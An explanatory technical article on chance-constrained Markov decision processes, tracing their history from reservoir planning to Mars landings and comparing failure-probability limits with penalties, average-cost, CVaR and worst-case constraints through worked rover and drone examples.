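# Chance-constrained Markov decision processes: limiting the probability of failure separately from the reward

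## Decision processes, policies and failure

A chance-constrained Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty. The agent earns reward as it goes and must keep its probability of failure below a limit that the designer sets beforehand. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) used the model to plan landings on Mars and the Moon. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of the model to aircraft collision avoidance and underground carbon dioxide storage.

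A more familiar approach in planning and reinforcement learning (where an agent learns by trial and error) is to reward progress, subtract a penalty for each failure, and have the agent maximise the total. A chance constraint leaves the failure probability out of that total and limits it directly.

### The Markov decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP, has no constraint. Picture a rover that has to cross rough ground to reach a rock worth sampling. With invented figures, its MDP has these parts:

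- The states S are the situations the agent can be in. The rover has four: at the start, on a gravel plain, at the rock, and overturned.
- The actions A are the agent's options. At the start the rover can drive straight across a boulder field or turn aside to the gravel plain.
- The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Crossing the boulders takes the rover to the rock with probability 0.9 and overturns it with probability 0.1. Reaching the gravel plain is safe. One more step from there takes the rover to the rock with probability 0.99 and overturns it with probability 0.01.
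- The reward R(s, a, s′) is a number for each move. Arriving at the rock earns 100 and every other move earns 0.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its face value. The rover's γ is 0.9.
- The horizon n is the number of actions in a run, here at most two. Some models have no horizon and let the run go on for ever, in which case a discount factor below 1 keeps the total finite.

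Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, use nearly the same list for a chance-constrained problem. They add a starting state and divide the states into safe states and failure states. In their model, entering any failure state ends the mission. The rover's only failure state is overturned.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A state therefore has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. Ayton and Williams give the example of an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. Each sample the vehicle takes changes its model of the surroundings, and its uncertainty about its own position typically grows with time, so the order in which it visits locations matters as well as the locations themselves. The state then has to include the whole history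 of samples and movements, which leads to an enormous number of states even in an environment of moderate size.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent acts. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each situation. A randomised policy assigns probabilities to the actions, so the rover might choose between boulders and gravel by tossing a weighted coin. Ayton and Williams concede that the best policy under a chance constraint may be randomised, but they use deterministic policies because mission planners can more easily interpret them and, if necessary, repeat them.

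The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards. Since chance decides how a run goes, the agent compares policies by their expected return, the average over all the runs that a policy could produce:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to n − 1.

The expected return of the boulder route is 0.9 × 100 = 90. On the gravel route the reward arrives one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the rover gets it with probability 0.99, which gives an expected return of 89.1. A rover that maximises expected return therefore drives over the boulders. It gains 0.9 in expected return but overturns in one run out of ten instead of one in a hundred.

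### When the agent cannot see its state

The rover above can always observe its exact position, but real sensors are noisy. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that has to infer its state. It extends the MDP with a set of possible observations and an observation model O(o | a, s′), which gives the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to the hidden state s′.

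In place of the state, the agent works with a belief b, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has done and observed so far. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule. With a finite number of states the revision is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum on the right predicts where the action has led. The factor in front of it then weighs each prediction by how well it fits the observation.

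Suppose the ground under a rover is either firm or loose, and the rover's belief assigns probability 0.8 to firm. The rover drives forward one metre. Over that distance, firm ground stays firm with probability 0.9, and loose ground changes to firm with probability 0.3. The predicted probability of firm ground is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, which leaves 0.22 for loose. The wheels then slip, which happens with probability 0.2 on firm ground and 0.7 on loose. Multiplying each prediction by the corresponding probability of a slip gives 0.78 × 0.2 = 0.156 for firm and 0.22 × 0.7 = 0.154 for loose. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.31, gives a new belief of about 0.50 for each, so one slip has more than doubled the probability of loose ground. A policy for this rover maps beliefs to actions. For example, the rover might drive on while the probability of loose ground is below 0.3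 and back out otherwise. Under that policy, it would now back out.

As Moss and colleagues explain, treating the belief as the state turns any POMDP into an MDP. The reward for an action in a given belief is the average of its rewards over the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities. If driving on earned 10 on firm ground and 2 on loose, its average reward under the rover's belief after the slip would be about 6. The resulting MDP has far more states than the original problem. Two hidden states give a continuum of beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1. With many hidden states, even updating a single belief takes a lot of computation, so engineers often approximate it. A Kalman filter summarises the belief by a mean and a spread, and a particle filter represents it by a set of sampled states.

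### Two ways to write failure into the problem

An agent that maximises expected return will risk any failure whose expected loss is smaller than the expected gain from taking the risk. The rover on the boulders does this. If it overturns, it loses the reward of 100 for the sample, but the reward doesn't account for the loss of the rover itself or the work it could have done afterwards. Ayton and Williams similarly note that policies with a high reward can depend on dangerous actions, with an unacceptably large chance of failure. To address this, the designer has to either add a penalty for failure to the reward or limit the probability of failure separately.

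To put it inside, the designer chooses a penalty weight λ, in units of reward, and has the agent lose that much when it fails. Writing F for the failure set (the states that the designer declares to be failures), the problem becomes

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − λ · 1{sₜ₊₁ ∈ F} ) ],

where the symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. In words: earn as much as possible, counting each failure as a loss of λ.

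To put it outside, the designer leaves the reward alone and chooses a risk bound Δ, which is a probability:

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

subject to: Pr( sₜ ∈ F for at least one t up to the horizon ) ≤ Δ.

The problem is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those that fail in at most a fraction Δ of runs. The probability on the left of the inequality is the policy's execution risk, measured here from the start of the run. Moss and colleagues let the failure set contain state-action pairs, so a manoeuvre can count as a failure in one state but not in another. Ono and colleagues minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and require a probability of at least 1 − Δ that the agent stays within a permitted region at every step. When the failure set consists of states, this is equivalent to limiting the probability of failure to Δ.

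With a penalty of λ for an accident, the rover's boulder route is worth 90 − 0.1λ and its gravel route is worth 89.1 − 0.009λ. The penalty term is smaller for gravel because an accident there is ten times less likely and happens a step later, so its penalty is discounted. The routes are worth the same when λ is about 9.9. The rover takes the boulder route below that value and the gravel route above it.

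With a risk bound of 0.05, a deterministic policy cannot use the boulder route, so the rover takes the gravel, at a risk of 0.01. A randomised policy could still cross the boulders in about 44% of runs and overturn in 5% of runs overall. A bound of 0.2 permits both routes, and the rover returns to the boulders. A bound of 0.005 permits neither, so the constrained problem has no solution, whereas the penalised problem has one for every λ.

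### From industrial planning to Mars landings

The term "chance-constrained" comes from operations research in the 1950s. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) sought rules for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated their method with an industrial example. They first found the best probability distributions, then looked for decision rules that came as close to those distributions as possible. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they defined the method more plainly as a kind of mathematical programming that allows constraint violations up to a stated probability. They also showed that, under certain conditions, such a problem has an equivalent with no random elements.

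Water engineers applied limits on the probability of failure to problems that resemble MDPs. A reservoir operator must repeatedly decide how much water to release without knowing how much will flow in, and a generous release today may leave too little for a dry season. Askew, Yeh and Hall (1971), in *Use of Monte Carlo Techniques in the Design and Operation*, complained that most methods for setting a reservoir's guaranteed output gave no probability of failing to meet it. They used random simulation to find the best contract levels for a reservoir with several uses, given a maximum permissible probability of failing to deliver.

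Three years later Askew (1974), in *Optimum Reservoir Operating Policies and the Imposition of a Reliability Constraint*, encountered the design problem in almost its present form. He used stochastic dynamic programming, which finds a policy by reasoning backwards from the last decision to the first, to maximize the expected net benefit in dollars. He found that the resulting policies could carry a significant probability of system failure, so he imposed a fixed penalty for each failure and used simulation to estimate how often the system still failed. In a second paper that year, *Chance‐constrained dynamic programing and the optimization of water resource systems*, he searched for the right penalty step by step within the dynamic program itself, and tried the procedure on four water systems. In *Use of risk premiums in chance‐constrained dynamic programing* (1975), he found that varying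 the discount rate could serve the same purpose as the penalty, and compared this to an investor demanding a higher premium from a less secure venture. The two formulations therefore began as parts of one procedure, in which Askew used the penalty to meet a required limit on failure.

Rossman addressed the same problem in 1977, using the term reliability constraints. According to Ono and colleagues, he limited the expected number of failures and used a Lagrangian method, which moves a constraint into the objective by giving it a weight. Ayton and Williams cite him for the chance constraint itself, though the expected number of failures and the probability of failure can differ. If one run in a hundred fails, and that run fails five times, the probability is 0.01 and the expected number is 0.05. Sniedovich (1979), in *Reliability‐constrained reservoir control problems*, considered constraints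 that apply to the entire life of a reservoir and developed a dynamic programming procedure for a class of them. Ono and colleagues considered the early chance-constrained work on water too specific to its field and short of theoretical justification.

Meanwhile, a more general theory developed for the constrained MDP (CMDP), in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping the average total of some other quantity under a limit. For example, a controller might maximise throughput while limiting delays. Eitan Altman's 1999 book became the standard reference. The theory requires the constraint, like the objective, to be an expected sum of one value per step. Ono and colleagues point out that the probability of failing at least once does not have that form as it stands.

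Chance constraints returned to prominence through control engineering. In the decade before 2014, researchers built them into model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead, acts, and plans again, and applied the result to the climate control of buildings and to power grids. Space missions also used limits on the probability of failure. For the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, ground operators decided whether to correct the spacecraft's course before it entered the atmosphere by comparing the probability of a safe landing with a threshold of 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, equivalent to risk bounds Δ of 0.09 and 0.04. Operators on Earth cannot make every decision, because signals take too long to arrive. When Curiosity landed in 2012, its descent took 7 minutes, while a radio signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. That year, a workshop of NASA and university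 experts named chance-constrained planning as a core component of the on-board software it proposed for future spacecraft.

Ono and colleagues' work came out of this setting two years later. They replaced the failure probability with the expected number of violations, which Rossman had limited. This number is never smaller than the probability, and it does have the form that the theory of constrained MDPs requires. They used it to plan Mars landings on real terrain data, with four million states at each time step. In 2016, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams extended the limit to problems with hidden states, using a search algorithm called RAO\*. In ConstrainedZero, Moss and colleagues later trained a neural network to estimate the failure probability directly from the agent's belief.

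## What a limit on failure probability says

The risk bound limited the probability that the rover would overturn at any point up to the horizon. Control engineers call such a limit a joint chance constraint, because it covers all the steps together. A run counts as one failure whether it enters the failure set F once or ten times.

"Joint chance constraint" can also mean a limit at a single step, as Wang and Gros (2022) point out in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*. In model predictive control, it can mean a limit over the steps the controller is currently planning, which are typically fewer than the mission has. Wang and Gros avoid the term and distinguish three constraints on a vehicle that has to satisfy m requirements, such as avoiding m obstacles, at each of N steps. An individual chance constraint limits the probability of violating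 one requirement at one step. A stage-wise constraint limits the probability of violating any of the m requirements at one step. A mission-wide constraint limits the probability of any of the mN possible violations, and is the joint chance constraint defined above.

### Steps, horizons and failure sets

A small limit on the probability of failure per step can still allow a large probability of failure over a whole run. Suppose an agent that has not yet failed has a 0.1% risk of failing at each step. It survives 100 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so it fails in about 9.5% of runs. Over 1,000 steps, it fails in about 63% of runs.

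Stage-wise constraints usually limit the probability of being in F at a given step instead, which leaves the risk of the run even less certain. If that probability is 0.1% at each of 100 steps, the risk of the run could be as low as 0.1%, if the same runs are in F at every step, or as high as 10%, if different runs are in F at each step. Wang and Gros consider the mission-wide limit arguably more meaningful for some tasks because it addresses the risk of the mission directly. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) draws the same contrast with classical stochastic model predictive control, which imposes its safety constraints independently at every step.

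Per-step limits remain popular partly because they are easier to compute with, and partly because some systems run indefinitely. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) explain in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that the probability of staying safe for ever is zero under mild assumptions about the system. No policy could then satisfy a joint constraint with Δ below 1. A limit on the whole run therefore needs either a fixed horizon or a run that ends by itself. In *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) plan for a drone without fixing a horizon, but each run ends when the drone finishes its route or runs out of charge.

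A risk bound means little without a stated horizon, because a longer run gives the same policy more chances to fail. The horizon can also serve as a deadline. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) considers agents that have to reach a goal but may get stuck on the way. If the designer counts every state except the goal as a failure at the last step, a rover that waits safely on the gravel until time runs out has failed, just like one that overturns. The constraint then guarantees that the agent reaches the goal in time with probability at least 1 − Δ.

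What counts as failure also depends on whether F contains states or state-action pairs. The agent fails by reaching a state in F or, if F contains pairs, as Moss and colleagues allow, by taking a listed action in the state it is paired with, whatever happens next. Suppose the designer lists "at the start, drive straight across" as a failure pair. The boulder route then has a failure probability of 1, even though the rover reaches the rock in nine runs out of ten. States are suited to describing accidents, while pairs are better for rules of conduct, such as a speed limit near people.

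### Why the limit is not a sum of per-step costs

A failure probability generally can't be written as an expected sum of per-step costs, which is the form that the theory of constrained MDPs requires. For example, suppose two drones each have a 5% probability of being in restricted airspace at each of two steps. The first drone stays where it is, so the same 5% of runs are inside at both steps. The second always leaves after one step, and a different 5% of runs enter. A cost of 1 for each step inside gives both drones an expected total of 0.10, but the probability of failure, meaning being inside at either step, is 0.05 for the first drone and 0.10 for the second. The probabilities differ because the two steps are correlated differently, which a cost that depends only on the current step can't capture. Wang and Gros give this correlation over time as the reason per-step constraints don't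 simply add up to a mission-wide one.

For a fixed policy π, it is still possible to compute the failure probability one step at a time, working backwards from the horizon. Khonji gives each state s a probability r(s) that the agent fails there, which is 1 for a certain failure and 0 for a safe state. The execution risk from the state at step k is then

ER(sₖ) = r(sₖ) + (1 − r(sₖ)) × Σ T(sₖ, π(sₖ), sₖ₊₁) ER(sₖ₊₁),

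where the sum runs over the possible next states, and ER(sₙ) = r(sₙ) at the end. The factor 1 − r(sₖ) prevents double counting, because only runs that have not failed yet can still have their first failure. For the rover on the gravel plain, the formula gives 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

Choosing actions for reward and risk together is difficult when a run continues after a failure. The expected reward then averages over all runs, including those that have already failed, while the execution risk is calculated only over runs that are still safe. The best action in a state may therefore depend on whether the agent has already failed, and the state might not record this.

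This difficulty disappears if failure ends the run. Shi and colleagues' drone has to visit a series of points, and it can meet a ground vehicle to recharge. Its energy use is random. The aim is to minimise the expected travel time while limiting the probability that the battery runs out. Shi and colleagues charge a cost of 1 for any move into the out-of-charge state and 0 for every other move. From that state the drone goes to a terminal state and stays there, so it can't incur the cost twice. The total cost of a run is therefore 1 if the drone fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so

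Pr(failure) = E[ Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where C is the cost of each move. The two sides are exactly equal, and the chance constraint has become an expected-cost constraint with limit Δ.

If the run continues after a failure, adding up a cost of 1 for each step in F gives only an upper bound. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events is never greater than the sum of their probabilities:

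Pr( s₁ ∈ F or … or sₙ ∈ F ) ≤ Pr( s₁ ∈ F ) + … + Pr( sₙ ∈ F ).

The right-hand side is the expected number of steps in F, which Ono and colleagues limit in their planning algorithm. A policy that keeps this sum below Δ also keeps the failure probability below Δ, so limiting the sum is safe, but it can rule out acceptable policies. Suppose a drone has a 1% probability of entering restricted airspace and, once inside, stays for five steps. The sum is 5%, so a 2% limit on it would rule out this policy, even though the failure probability is only half the limit.

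How far the sum exceeds the true risk depends on how failures cluster. In the example of 100 steps at 0.1% each, the sum is 10% and the true risk is 9.5%. Ono and colleagues cite a result that the gap is of the order of Δ² when failures at different steps are independent. At a risk of 1%, the gap is about 0.005 percentage points, and they describe the loss in practice as very small. Schmid and colleagues call such approximations conservative, especially over long horizons. The two judgements are compatible because independence is a favourable case, whereas a failure that persists adds to the sum at every step it lasts. Counting only entries into F, as Shi and colleagues do, would correct the five-step example, but it would still count an agent twice if it left F and came back.

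An exact method has to record whether the agent has already failed. Wang and Gros obtained one by adding to the state a variable that is itself a function, which made the problem significantly harder to solve. A year later Schmid and colleagues showed that a single yes-or-no variable is enough. Their variable b equals 1 while the run has been safe so far. It drops to 0 when the agent first enters F and stays there:

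bₜ₊₁ = bₜ if sₜ₊₁ is outside F, and 0 otherwise.

The average of b at the end of the run is exactly the probability of a safe run. Adding b at most doubles the number of states. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) also uses b, but with a different solution method.

Under the joint constraint, once b is 0 the run counts as failed whatever the agent does next. Further failures add nothing to the failure probability, so the optimal policy from then on maximises only the reward, which designers may not want. If each further minute in restricted airspace does further harm, the designer should limit the expected number of steps in F. The sum in Boole's inequality is then the exact quantity to limit, rather than an approximation. Schmid and colleagues add that the optimal policies may be "controversial" in many applications. Where every safe action gives a low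 reward, the best policy may choose actions that are likely to break the safety limit and compensate by being more cautious elsewhere.

### What discounting does to the limit

The expected cost equals the failure probability only if the costs are summed without discounting. Many constrained MDPs, however, discount the costs as well as the rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 adds only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, to the total cost.

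A designer might set a limit of 0.05 on the discounted total and mistake it for a 5% limit on failure. That limit would allow a policy that fails at step 100 in nearly 14% of runs. A policy that is certain to fail at step 500 has a discounted total of less than 0.007, so it would satisfy even a limit of 0.01. Postponing a failure also lowers the total, even if the agent still fails before the horizon.

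The discounted total is a probability only when the mission has a fixed chance of ending after each step for reasons unrelated to the agent. If that chance is 1%, the probability that the mission is still going after 100 steps is 0.37, and the discounted total is the probability that the agent fails before the mission ends. Without such a reason for discounting, the costs in the constraint should count in full, though the reward can keep its discount factor.

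Similarly, *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) does not discount resource use, because limits on resources typically represent energy or time. For example, a battery loses as much charge in the hundredth minute of a flight as in the first.

### Limits on a cumulative cost

Sometimes no single state is a failure, but too much of something over the whole run is. A rover's wheels may tolerate a certain amount of wear, or a battery a certain amount of use. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study constraints of this kind:

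Pr( Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) > d ) ≤ Δ,

where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s and d is the budget for the run. Here the discount factor is part of the definition of the total, so the probability is exact. The designer still has to decide whether a discounted total is the right thing to limit. For wheel wear it would not be.

The rover's position doesn't show how much of the budget is left, so position alone is not enough to calculate the risk. The solution is to add the remaining budget to the state. It starts at d, and each action reduces it by that action's cost. The constraint is violated when the remaining budget b falls below zero, so the enlarged problem has an ordinary failure set, namely all the states with b < 0. Leaving out the discount factor, the probability q of overspending under a policy π follows a step-by-step rule:

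q(s, b, t) = Σ T(s, a, s′) q(s′, b − c(s, a), t + 1), with a = π(s, b, t),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the horizon q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rover has two moves left and a budget of 3 units of wear. A move costs 2 units on rough ground and 1 on smooth ground. The rover is now on rough ground, and after the first move it will be on rough ground again with probability 0.3. The first move leaves it with 1 unit. A second rough move would take the budget to −1, while a smooth one would take it to 0, which the constraint permits, so the risk of overspending is 0.3. If the budget were 4 units instead, the risk would be zero. A policy that can depend on the remaining budget can therefore choose a safer route with 3 units and the shortest route with 4.

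Dimitrova and colleagues use the same construction for a stricter limit that must hold in every possible run. They send the agent to a dead-end state when it takes an action whose cost would exceed the remaining budget. Schmid and colleagues' yes-or-no variable is the simplest case of a budget. If each step in F has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0, the first failure exceeds the budget.

With 1,000 original states and 100 possible budget levels, the enlarged problem has 100,000 combinations, and a second budget with as many levels would multiply that number by 100 again. If costs can take any value, the designer has to round them. Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and each cost up, so that a policy that passes the rounded test also satisfies the original limit. However, a policy whose total often ends just below d may fail the test. Because they consider runs without end, they also have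 to stop counting costs after a finite number of steps. With γ = 0.99, their formula requires 922 steps before the remaining discounted costs can add at most 0.01 in total. This recursion is the basis of what they call Bellman distributional certificates, which they use to check learned policies.

### What "99% safe" can refer to

So far, the designer has known T, and the only randomness has been in where each action leads. In this setting, "99% safe" means that on average 99 out of 100 runs avoid failure. But researchers also use "chance-constrained MDP" for problems in which the probability does not describe the outcome of an individual run.

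In one such group of problems, the transition probabilities are certain but the rewards or costs are random. Xia, Liu and Lisser (2023), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence*, define a chance-constrained MDP in this way. For each requirement k there is a table of rewards, one for every state and action, and chance determines the figures in the table. For any given table, a policy has an expected discounted total. The constraint is that this total reaches a threshold ξₖ with a stated probability:

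Pr( expected total of reward k ≥ ξₖ ) ≥ 0.99.

The 99% refers to the possible tables. The quantity inside the brackets is an average over runs, so many individual runs may fall short of the threshold even when the constraint holds. For Xia and colleagues, a "joint" constraint means that all the requirements hold together with the stated probability, whereas in control "joint" refers to all the steps of a run.

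A designer may also be uncertain about the model itself. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, start from the fact that designers typically estimate the parameters of an MDP from data, so a policy's actual performance often differs from what they expected. Their percentile criterion looks for the policy π with the highest guaranteed level of performance y:

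maximise y over π and y, subject to: Pr( J(π) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability is over the possible values of the parameters, and J(π) is the expected return under each of them. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the result as a guarantee with respect to parameter uncertainty, not the "internal" uncertainty that remains when the parameters are known. It adds that the problem is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method works in every case. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) says the practical purpose is to reduce the chance that a deployed policy disappoints its stakeholders.

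*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) obtains such a guarantee differently. It uses a history of observations to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. With β = 0.01, the designer has 99% confidence that the policy performs at least as well as its calculated worst case, though that worst case could still include a high rate of failure.

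The difference between random outcomes and an uncertain model matters most when the agent acts many times in the same environment. Suppose a designer considers 100 models of a rover's terrain equally plausible. Under policy A, 1% of runs fail in each model. Under policy B, no runs fail in 99 of the models, and every run fails in the other one. A single run has a 1% probability of failure under either policy. Over 1,000 runs on the same terrain, A should fail about ten times, while B will fail either never or 1,000 times. A designer who plans to send a whole fleet would probably view the two policies very differently.

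Distributionally robust versions are for cases where the designer may not know the right probability distribution for the uncertain parameters. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) describes the uncertainty by nested sets of parameter values, each with its own confidence level. Xia and colleagues start from a reference distribution for the rewards and require the constraint to hold for every distribution within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of it. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For individual constraints, this is equivalent to requiring the constraint to hold with a higher probability under the reference distribution alone. By their formula, allowing a divergence of up to 0.01 raises a 99% requirement to about 99.84%, so the permitted probability of violation falls from 1% to about 0.16%.

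Dimitrova and colleagues consider a set of possible transition functions and require the probability of reaching an error state to stay below the limit for each of them, so the limit applies to the worst case. "99% safe" then means at least 99% of runs succeed on average, whichever transition function in the set is correct. This is a stronger guarantee than the same figure for a single known transition function, provided the set contains the true one.

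Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025), in *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, make both the costs and the transition probabilities random. Their constraint is

Pr( expected discounted cost k ≤ ξₖ for every k ) ≥ p₁,

where the probability covers both kinds of uncertainty. They believe they were the first to let costs and transition probabilities be random together, although Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, had already studied MDPs with uncertainty in both. With p₁ = 0.99, the designer can be 99% sure that the average costs are within their limits, if the assumed distribution is right. Since those average costs are discounted, setting a cost of 1 for failure would not turn ξₖ into a limit on the failure probability.

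A complete safety claim for an agent that learns from data needs two probabilities, and Lu and Yi's main theorem gives both. With probability at least 1 − ζ over the samples used for learning, their method returns a policy that exceeds its budget in at most a fraction Δ of runs. With ζ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.01, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs will stay within the budget. More data lets the designer choose a smaller ζ, but even with perfect knowledge of the model, the policy may still exceed its budget in 1% of runs.

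## How it differs from limits on average cost, tail cost and the worst case

Instead of limiting the probability of failure, a designer who keeps safety separate from the reward can limit the average cost of a run or the average cost of the worst runs, or forbid violations altogether.

Suppose each run of a rover has a budget of d = 2 units of wheel wear, and the designer accepts a 5% probability of exceeding it, so Δ = 0.05. Here are four possible policies, with invented figures:

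| Wear per run | Average | Average over the worst 5% of runs | Probability of exceeding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every run | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 in 5% of runs, otherwise 0 | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 3 in 10% of runs, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 10% |
| 20 in 0.2% of runs, otherwise 0 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.2% |

### Limits on the average

A constrained MDP limits the average cost, E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost of a run. All four policies satisfy this limit, including the one that exceeds the budget in 10% of runs, because low-cost runs offset high-cost ones in the average. The first two policies have the same average, so any limit on the average accepts both or rejects both, even though one never exceeds the budget and the other does so in 5% of runs.

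A low enough limit on the average does guarantee the chance constraint, provided that costs are never negative. Each run that costs d or more then adds at least d to the average, weighted by its probability, and the other runs add at least 0. So E[C] ≥ d × Pr(C ≥ d), which rearranges to Markov's inequality:

Pr( C ≥ d ) ≤ E[C] / d.

If the average cost is at most Δ·d, the probability of exceeding the budget is therefore at most Δ. For the rover, the average must be at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, a twentieth of its budget. Only the last policy in the table meets this limit. The first never exceeds the budget, but its average is ten times the limit. The bound is exact only when every run costs either nothing or exactly d, as in the drone example, where running out of charge cost 1 and every other run cost 0. The rover's wheels wear a little in every run, so the limit on its average cost is stricter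 than necessary.

No looser limit on the average would be enough without further information about the costs. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a non-negative cost with an average of at most μ can still exceed a larger threshold d with any probability below μ/d. For example, a policy that costs 2.04 in 49% of runs and nothing in the others exceeds a budget of 2 almost half the time, even though its average cost is just under 1.

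Researchers in safe reinforcement learning typically choose limits on the average first, partly because they are easier to work with. Lu and Yi explain that the average cost is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so a planner that knows the transition probabilities can use linear programming. A chance constraint depends on whole runs and generally lacks this structure. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a limit on an average can replace a chance constraint under certain conditions. They assign a cost of 1 to every unsafe step and require a discount factor close enough to 1 and a short enough horizon, so that discounting doesn't shrink the cost of a late failure too much.

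### The average over the worst runs

The third column of the table shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. For a fraction Δ, it is the average cost over the worst Δ of runs. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, give a formula that, in the notation used here, reads

CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/Δ) × E[ max(C − ν, 0) ] }.

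The minimum occurs at the value at risk, the smallest cost that at most a fraction Δ of runs exceed. For the policy that costs 20 in 5% of runs, the value at risk is 0, and the formula gives 0 + 20 × 1 = 20.

A chance constraint requires the value at risk to be at most d. CVaR is the average cost of the worst Δ of runs, and each of those runs costs at least the value at risk, so CVaR is at least the value at risk too. The chance constraint therefore holds whenever CVaR is at most d. The converse is false, because the policy that costs 20 in 5% of runs satisfies the chance constraint with a CVaR ten times the budget.

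A limit on CVaR is still less strict than the limit from Markov's inequality. When costs are non-negative, the worst fraction Δ of runs contributes Δ × CVaR to the overall average, and the other runs can't reduce it, so an average of at most Δ·d keeps CVaR at or below d. The reverse doesn't hold, because the policy that always costs 1 meets the CVaR limit but not the Markov one.

CVaR also accounts for how bad the failures are. If the cost of 20 in 5% of runs rose to 2,000, the probability of exceeding the budget would still be 5%, but CVaR would rise from 20 to 2,000. A CVaR limit can therefore rule out a policy even if its failures are rare. If the cost is 20 in only 1% of runs, the worst 5% average 4, which is over the limit of 2. Whether that policy is unacceptable depends on whether a cost of 20 is ten times as bad as a cost of 2.

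Chow and colleagues recommend value at risk, and hence a chance constraint, when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot's collision with an obstacle. They consider CVaR more informative in finance, where an unlikely loss can be very large. If all failures are equally bad, CVaR adds nothing to the failure probability, because with a cost of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, it equals that probability divided by Δ, capped at 1. Recent algorithms for safe reinforcement learning also constrain CVaR, for instance in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026).

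*Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts several of these limits into one formula. The formula ranks the possible runs from lowest to highest cost and takes a weighted average of their costs. Equal weights give the ordinary average, equal weights on only the highest-cost runs give CVaR, and all the weight on the single highest-cost run gives a worst-case limit. A chance constraint puts all the weight on the cost level that a fraction Δ of runs exceed.

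The paper also measures how much stricter limits reduce the return in a small ten-step problem. Without a limit, the best policy earned 25 at an average cost of 25. With a cost limit of 15, the best policy whose actions depended only on the current state earned 15.00 when the limit applied to the average over all runs, 12.07 when it applied to the average over the worst half, and 9.40 when it applied to the average over the worst tenth. When the policy could also take into account how its accumulated cost compared with other runs, the returns were 15.00, 14.40 and 13.93. Compared with limiting the average over all runs, the strictest limit then reduced the return by 1.07 instead of 5.60, so most of the original reduction in this problem came from the policy's inability to respond to its own past costs.

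### Allowing no violations

With Δ = 0, the constraint must hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, so a policy violates it if a bad outcome has any chance of happening. The constraint is feasible if the agent always has an action whose possible outcomes are all safe and all leave it with another such action. The first policy in the table satisfies this constraint for the wear budget, but the last one violates it, even though it exceeds the budget in only 0.2% of runs.

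The rover that chose between boulders and gravel could overturn on either route, so no policy could satisfy a worst-case constraint. If it could also stay where it was, it could satisfy the constraint, but only by staying there and earning nothing. Random disturbances cause the same difficulty in control problems. If wind can push a drone any distance with a tiny probability, no action is certain to keep it out of restricted airspace.

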